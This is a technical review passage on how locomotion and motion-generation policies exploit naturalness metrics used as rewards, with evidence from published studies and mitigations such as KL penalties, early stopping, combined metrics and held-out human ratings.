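A metric that usually agrees with people about which of two clips looks better may seem a good training reward. But training searches for whatever movement scores highest, including movement that was in nobody's test set. The argument that a policy will game the metric has three premises:

1. The metric is an imperfect stand-in for naturalness.
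2. Some unwanted gaits score at least as well on it as a good walk.
3. Training can reach those gaits.

Every metric so far is imperfect, but that alone does limited harm. Suppose each gait's score is its true quality plus an independent random error of the same typical size. Such a metric would agree with a perfect judge about which of two random gaits is better 75% of the time. If a designer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 gaits, about half of its lead in score over the average gait is error, but the other half is real, so the gait is still much better than average.

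The outcome changes if one gait in a thousand is worthless but the metric scores it far too high. Random pairs almost never include that gait, so agreement stays near 75%, but a search for the highest score will find it. The argument so depends mainly on whether such gaits exist and whether training reaches them.

### Unwanted gaits with high scores

For each type of metric, the table lists the easiest unwanted solution among the test gaits. "Reasoned" means the result follows from the calculations in earlier sections.

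| Metric used as reward | Unwanted gait | Score compared with the good walk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport, absorbed power subtracted | Hop | About equal | Observed on four legs, in the pronk of Fu and colleagues' robot |
| Cost of transport, absorbed power added | Shuffle, if the legs are light | Better | Reasoned |
| Symmetry of peaks | Hop | Equal | Reasoned; Abdolhosseini and colleagues saw occasional hops when they trained for symmetry |
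| Contact timing | Shuffle, slowed to two low steps a second | Equal | Reasoned |
| Raw jerk | Glide with a soft landing | Better | Reasoned |
| Error against one recording | Loop | Better | Reasoned |
| Fréchet distance on joint angles | Glide | Equal | Reasoned |
| Adversarial motion prior | Loop | About equal | Known as mode collapse |

The last row has some support from practice. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes mode collapse as a failure in which the policy settles on a few movements that reliably fool the classifier and ignores the rest of the recordings.

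Feng and colleagues propose minimizing their divergence indices during training. None of those indices measures foot sliding, so a gait trained this way could also glide.

The table omits the limp because no metric scores it better than the good walk, although several fail to detect it. A policy might drift into a limp, but the metric would not reward it for doing so. When two gaits score equally, other parts of the reward determine which one training favours. For example, an effort penalty would favour low steps over high ones if both satisfied the contact timing.

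Whether training produces an unwanted gait depends on the body and the training conditions. A program that only generates joint positions can slide a foot freely. A simulated robot on a floor with normal friction has to do extra work to slide, so an effort penalty discourages sliding. Starting from a random pose makes hopping less likely, and a robot that is pushed during training cannot repeat exactly the same stride.

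### Too little and too much weight on energy

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, tested how the weight of an energy term changes a robot's gait. They trained a single policy for all speeds on a Unitree Go1, whereas Fu and colleagues trained one policy for each speed. Their reward was

R = (R_motion + α · R_energy) · exp(−R_aux)

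R_energy = exp(−Σ|τ||q̇| / (1000|vₓ| + 500|ω|))

R_motion is highest when the robot follows the commanded velocity. R_aux combines penalties for collisions, a tilted trunk and abrupt commands. α weights the energy term. Because of the absolute values, braking is penalized as much as pushing.

| Energy weight α | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot bounces at every speed, with all four feet landing almost together |
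| 0.5 | Cost of transport remains much higher than at 1.0 |
| 1.0 | It walks up to about 0.4 m/s, then moves its legs in diagonal pairs, with airborne phases above about 1.7 m/s |
| 1.5 | It stops moving when commanded to go faster than 1.9 m/s |

With α = 1.0, the robot trotted at 1.5 m/s, the speed at which Fu and colleagues' robot pronked. The robots and rewards differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that subtracting absorbed power favoured the pronk.

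The robot that stopped was saving energy, but standing still was not necessarily the best solution under the reward. The reward for forward speed is exp(−(v − v_command)²/0.25), which is close to zero until the robot nearly reaches the commanded speed. Suppose the command is 2 m/s and moving takes 200 J per metre. With α = 1.5, and leaving out turning and the auxiliary penalties, full speed earns 2.23. Standing still earns 1.5 if the formula counts it as using no energy, and moving at 1 m/s earns only 1.25. A stationary robot would therefore lose reward by speeding up a little, even though full speed would earn the most. Training can end in an unwanted solution because gradual changes towards a better one would first lower the reward.

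Liang and colleagues also found that energy and velocity terms alone did not produce proper behaviour, so they added the auxiliary penalties. With these penalties and the same energy weight, a simulated ANYmal-C, a different four-legged robot, also changed from walking to trotting. A suitable weight may therefore carry over between some robots.

### Natural walking from effort and pain

The best evidence that gaming is avoidable comes from simulated people with muscles. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained policies without showing them any recorded movement. Their reward was speed minus effort minus pain:

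- The speed term is exp(−(v − 1.2)²) below 1.2 m/s and 1 above it, so there is no reward for going faster.
- The effort term is α(t)a³ + w₁(u − u_prev)² + w₂N, where a is muscle activity, u is the command to the muscles and N is the number of muscles above 15% activity.
- The pain term penalizes torque from joints pressed against their limits and any force on a foot above 1.2 times body weight.

A heavy effort penalty from the start made learning collapse, so the researchers let its weight α(t) rise while the policy walked well and fall when it did not. They used the same reward for four body models. They then measured the share of the gait cycle in which the average simulated curve stayed within one standard deviation of the human average.

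| Body model | Muscles | Match with people | Distance on sloping tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0918, two dimensions | 18 | 0.67 | 10.4 m |
| H1622, three dimensions | 22 | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| H2190, three dimensions | 90 | 0.50 | 10.6 m |
| MyoLeg, three dimensions | 80 | 0.43 | – |

If healthy people's values are normally distributed around the average, a randomly chosen person would be within one standard deviation of it about 68% of the time. The two simpler models, with a match of 0.67, are therefore about as typical as a real person on this measure. A conventional controller based on reflexes matched people about as well on H0918 (0.68), but it covered only 2.5 m on the sloping tiles. The learned policies had trained only on flat ground.

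The gaits still had clear faults. The two simpler models did not roll properly over the ankle. Of the two complex models, H2190 bent its knees too little, and MyoLeg swayed from side to side and lacked the two peaks of ground force in each step. Both also swung their legs less passively than people do.

Human data still influenced the result because the researchers used it to tune the reward weights. The match in the table also comes from the most human-like version saved during ten training runs, and choosing the best of many versions inflates the score. If 100 equally good versions differed only by random error with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best would score about 0.10 above average. The figures show that this reward can lead to human-like walking, but not how often.

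Some policies in the study also gamed the reward. Without the pain term, policies bent the knees backwards against their limits, which kept the legs straight with little muscle activity. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded maximum speed and removed the effort term. The models often crossed their legs and hopped instead of running, until the researchers penalized collisions between body parts.

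Rewards based on cost of transport or metabolic energy sometimes produced low muscle activity, but the movement was less human-like. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that saving energy isn't enough to produce a human-like gait when the learning algorithm is this flexible. In Veerkamp and colleagues' study, minimizing cost of transport did reproduce human joint angles fairly well, but reflexes controlled the muscles. A reflex controller can produce fewer gaits than a neural network, including fewer unwanted ones.

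### Which features of the body helped?

Muscles and joint limits restrict how a body can move, so they may have made human-like solutions easier to find. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that elastic tendons and softer foot contacts may also have helped. The simulator for H0918, H1622 and H2190 includes both, while MyoLeg, the least human-like of the four, has rigid tendons and contacts.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tendons, because MyoLeg also has different muscle geometry, a differently shaped foot, movable toes and no joint between pelvis and trunk. Its match is only 0.07 below that of H2190, and its results varied more between training runs. A better test would be to train the same body with elastic and with rigid tendons, leaving everything else unchanged.

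The number of muscles may have mattered more. The match fell from 0.73 with 22 muscles to 0.50 with 90 in the same simulator. More muscles give a policy more ways to satisfy the reward, but they also make the body harder to control. H2190 also has a movable trunk. Any of these differences could explain the decline.

Robots lack most of these features, so designers often specify the desired movement more directly. In *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025) trained a Unitree G1 without recordings but rewarded straight knees in stance and coordinated arm and leg swing. Some human-like features do not require muscles, since the BRUCE robot learned to walk with straight knees by saving energy. Still, *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes natural,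 human-like locomotion without motion capture as an open challenge.

### Training a motion generator on MotionCritic

A score learned from human choices should be harder to game than energy use or symmetry because it responds to many faults at once. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* tested this by training the motion generator MDM to raise its MotionCritic score. MDM had already completed 350,000 training steps on recorded movement, and the researchers added 800 more that combined its original objective with a reward from MotionCritic.

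Action recognition in the table is how often a separate network recognizes the action MDM was supposed to generate. The last column measures how much clips of the same action differ.

| Step | MotionCritic score | Fréchet distance | Action recognition | Variation within an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% | 2.15 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.14 | 98% | 2.46 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% | 2.63 |
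| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% | 2.42 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% | 2.43 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% | 3.04 |

Up to step 600, the MotionCritic score rose by 4.4 points while the other measures changed little. Over the next 100 steps, the Fréchet distance tripled and recognition errors rose from 2% to 8%. By step 800, the score had returned to about its step 600 value, but the network could no longer recognize 12% of actions.

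The researchers also asked five new volunteers to compare clips from five stages of training. Their preference for the generated movement increased as training progressed. The researchers mention evaluations every 200 steps, so the volunteers probably compared clips from steps 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800, and may not have seen any from step 700, where the score peaked.

The Fréchet distance may have been wrong, but that would not fully explain the results. People had preferred MDM's clips to the HumanAct12 recordings even before this training, so movement could improve by becoming less like the recordings. In that case, however, the distance would more likely have risen gradually as the score improved, rather than jumping suddenly after step 600. An error in the distance also doesn't explain the loss of recognizable actions, although the two are usually measured with the same network and so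 are not independent evidence.

A better explanation is that the researchers hid the action labels, so volunteers could prefer a smooth clip that no longer showed the requested action. The movement may have kept looking better while the generator got worse at following instructions. If so, training went too far after step 600, but ratings of naturalness could not reveal it. The equivalent for a robot would be a natural-looking walk at the wrong speed.

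The researchers saw more direct gaming when they removed a limit on the reward. The generator then raised the scores of a few motions, which increased the average but made the results worse overall. For example, if 5% of clips gain 60 points and the rest gain none, the average rises by 3. To prevent this, the researchers stopped rewarding scores above 12, roughly the highest that recorded movement receives.

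They advise against using MotionCritic both to train a model and to evaluate it, which would make the evaluation circular.

### Learned rewards for simulated walkers

No published study appears to have trained a walking policy directly on a score learned from human choices, such as MotionCritic. Researchers have, however, trained policies on fixed scores learned from recorded movement. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, first trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded clips. During policy training, they added noise to ten-frame clips of the policy's movement and asked the fixed model to predict that noise. The reward was

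r = exp(−w · average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖²)

where ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the prediction and w is a weight. The prediction is more accurate for movement that resembles the recordings. The average covers three noise levels, because low noise makes the score sensitive to jitter while moderate noise is more useful for correcting larger faults.

The policy learned to move at commanded speeds of 1.2 to 6.8 m/s, and to change gait between them, from only three seconds of recorded walking, jogging and running. This is evidence that such a reward doesn't have to produce the loop, which keeps the same stride at every speed. But the ten-frame clips are too short to show whether successive strides are identical.

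Mu and colleagues report movement similar in quality to that produced by adversarial motion priors. Researchers can reuse a fixed score for other policies, but if a policy finds a movement that the score overrates, the error remains throughout training. An adversarial classifier keeps learning from the policy's latest movement, so it can correct such an error, but this also means the reward keeps changing.

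*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) shows what those changes can do. In one of its walking tasks, a policy trained with an adversarial motion prior learned the movement and then got worse. The paper compares this approach with its own fixed reward, which measures how close movement is to the recordings, using evaluation measures that neither reward used directly. For ordinary walking, the average pose error after dynamic time warping was 0.51 for both.

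The methods differed more on a mummy-style walk learned from a single clip. The adversarial policy had a lower pose error than the fixed-reward policy, 0.41 compared with 0.66, but it moved much less smoothly. Its spectral arc length was −13.84, while the fixed-reward policy's was −4.72 and the recording's was −4.71.

Adding a reward for forward motion and staying upright had a similar effect. Pose error for walking improved from 0.49 to 0.42, but spectral arc length went from −7.1 to −8.7, further from the recorded value of −5.4. The smoothness scores varied considerably between training runs, so the size of this change is uncertain. Diwan and colleagues also report that velocity and jerk became less like those in the recordings.

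A learned reward can also favour stillness. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), fine-tuning a video editor on a learned reward reduced movement by 61%, even though the videos matched their text instructions better. A reward more sensitive to movement kept the amount of movement near its original level. A walking policy has to reach a commanded speed, so it can't stop moving entirely, but it could learn to keep its arms and trunk still.

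### Limiting how far training can go

The usual way to limit drift is to subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model:

objective = average score − β · KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty works best if the starting model already moves well. *EasyTune* (2026), a method for fine-tuning motion generators, reports that some models exaggerated part of an instruction and recommends such a penalty in response. One model, asked for a person who lifts a foot and puts it back down, generated a person who kept lifting it.

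The penalty in the MotionCritic experiment compared each version of the generator with the previous one instead of the starting model, so it limited how quickly the generator changed but not how much it could change in total. The original training objective still encouraged the generator to match the recordings, but not strongly enough to prevent the changes after step 600.

A policy that learns from scratch has no natural starting point to stay close to, but a motion prior can serve a similar purpose by rewarding movement that resembles the recordings. The frequent falls of the Tracking policy in *Predictive Style Matching* suggest that holding a policy too closely to a recording causes other problems.

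Early stopping is simpler, and *EasyTune* also recommends it. Researchers save versions of the model during training and choose one using separate validation data. The choice must not depend only on the score used as the training objective. In the MotionCritic experiment, using that score alone would have meant choosing the version from step 700, while using either action recognition or the Fréchet distance would have meant stopping by step 600.

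### Using several metrics at once

Combining metrics can rule out solutions that a single metric would allow. Half-cycle symmetry, foot clearance and sliding speed would together expose every test gait except the loop. Detecting the loop would also require testing at other speeds or measuring variation between strides.

*MotionRFT* (2026) compared fine-tuning a motion generator on one reward, using *EasyTune*, with fine-tuning it on several.

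| Measure | Recordings | Starting model | One reward | Several rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.002 | 0.450 | 0.194 | 0.137 |
| Foot floating | 0.0781 | 0.1941 | 0.1685 | 0.1224 |
| Jitter | 0.0219 | 0.0101 | 0.0127 | 0.0085 |
| Amount of movement | 0.0452 | 0.0341 | 0.0317 | 0.0357 |

The paper treats the higher jitter with one reward as a decline in quality. But the recordings have more jitter than any of the models, so the single reward moved jitter closer to recorded movement, and the combined reward moved it further away. The other three rows are better evidence for using several rewards. In particular, the amount of movement fell with one reward and rose with several.

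When metrics are combined in a weighted sum, a large improvement in one can offset a fault in another. If sliding at 0.1 m/s lowers the score by only 0.02 and a smoother landing raises it by 0.05, the policy scores higher by sliding. A firm limit on sliding speed would prevent this. Schumacher and colleagues follow a similar principle when they increase the weight on effort only while the policy walks well enough.

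Additional rewards can also discourage a model from improving the metric at the expense of its task. *FlowHMR* (2026) reconstructs human movement from video and rewards motions that a simulated body can follow. That reward alone might favour easy movements that differ from the video, so it also rewards agreement with the recorded motion. For a walking policy, rewards for matching the commanded speed and recovering from pushes can serve the same purpose.

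### Metrics and raters kept out of training

A metric that plays no part in training can reveal faults that the reward misses, as smoothness did for the mummy-style walk. Liu and colleagues use HumanScore only for evaluation. To remain separate, a metric also has to play no part in choosing reward weights or saved versions. In Schumacher and colleagues' study, both choices depended on human data.

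A check for whether a metric was optimized also has to cover earlier training. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) compares two ways of steering BFM-Zero, an existing humanoid controller, and scores human-likeness with that controller's own motion classifier. Neither method optimizes the classifier's score in this comparison, which makes the result more credible. But if the controller was originally trained against the classifier, a method that stays closer to the controller's usual movements has an advantage. A further experiment adds the classifier to the search objective, so it can no longer serve as an independent check on that search.

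New human ratings are the most direct check on appearance. *PhyMotion* (2026) trained a video generator with a reward based on three-dimensional human movement, then asked people to compare 1,487 pairs of videos. Its model had the highest Elo score, ahead of several others, including a much larger one. Automatic metrics that were not part of the training reward also improved.

The ratings must cover any quality that training could have made worse. For a gait, the clips should show the commanded speed, the floor, some pushes, and walking at several speeds. Researchers need to measure energy use separately. If they use the ratings to train the next policy, they need new clips and preferably new raters to evaluate it.
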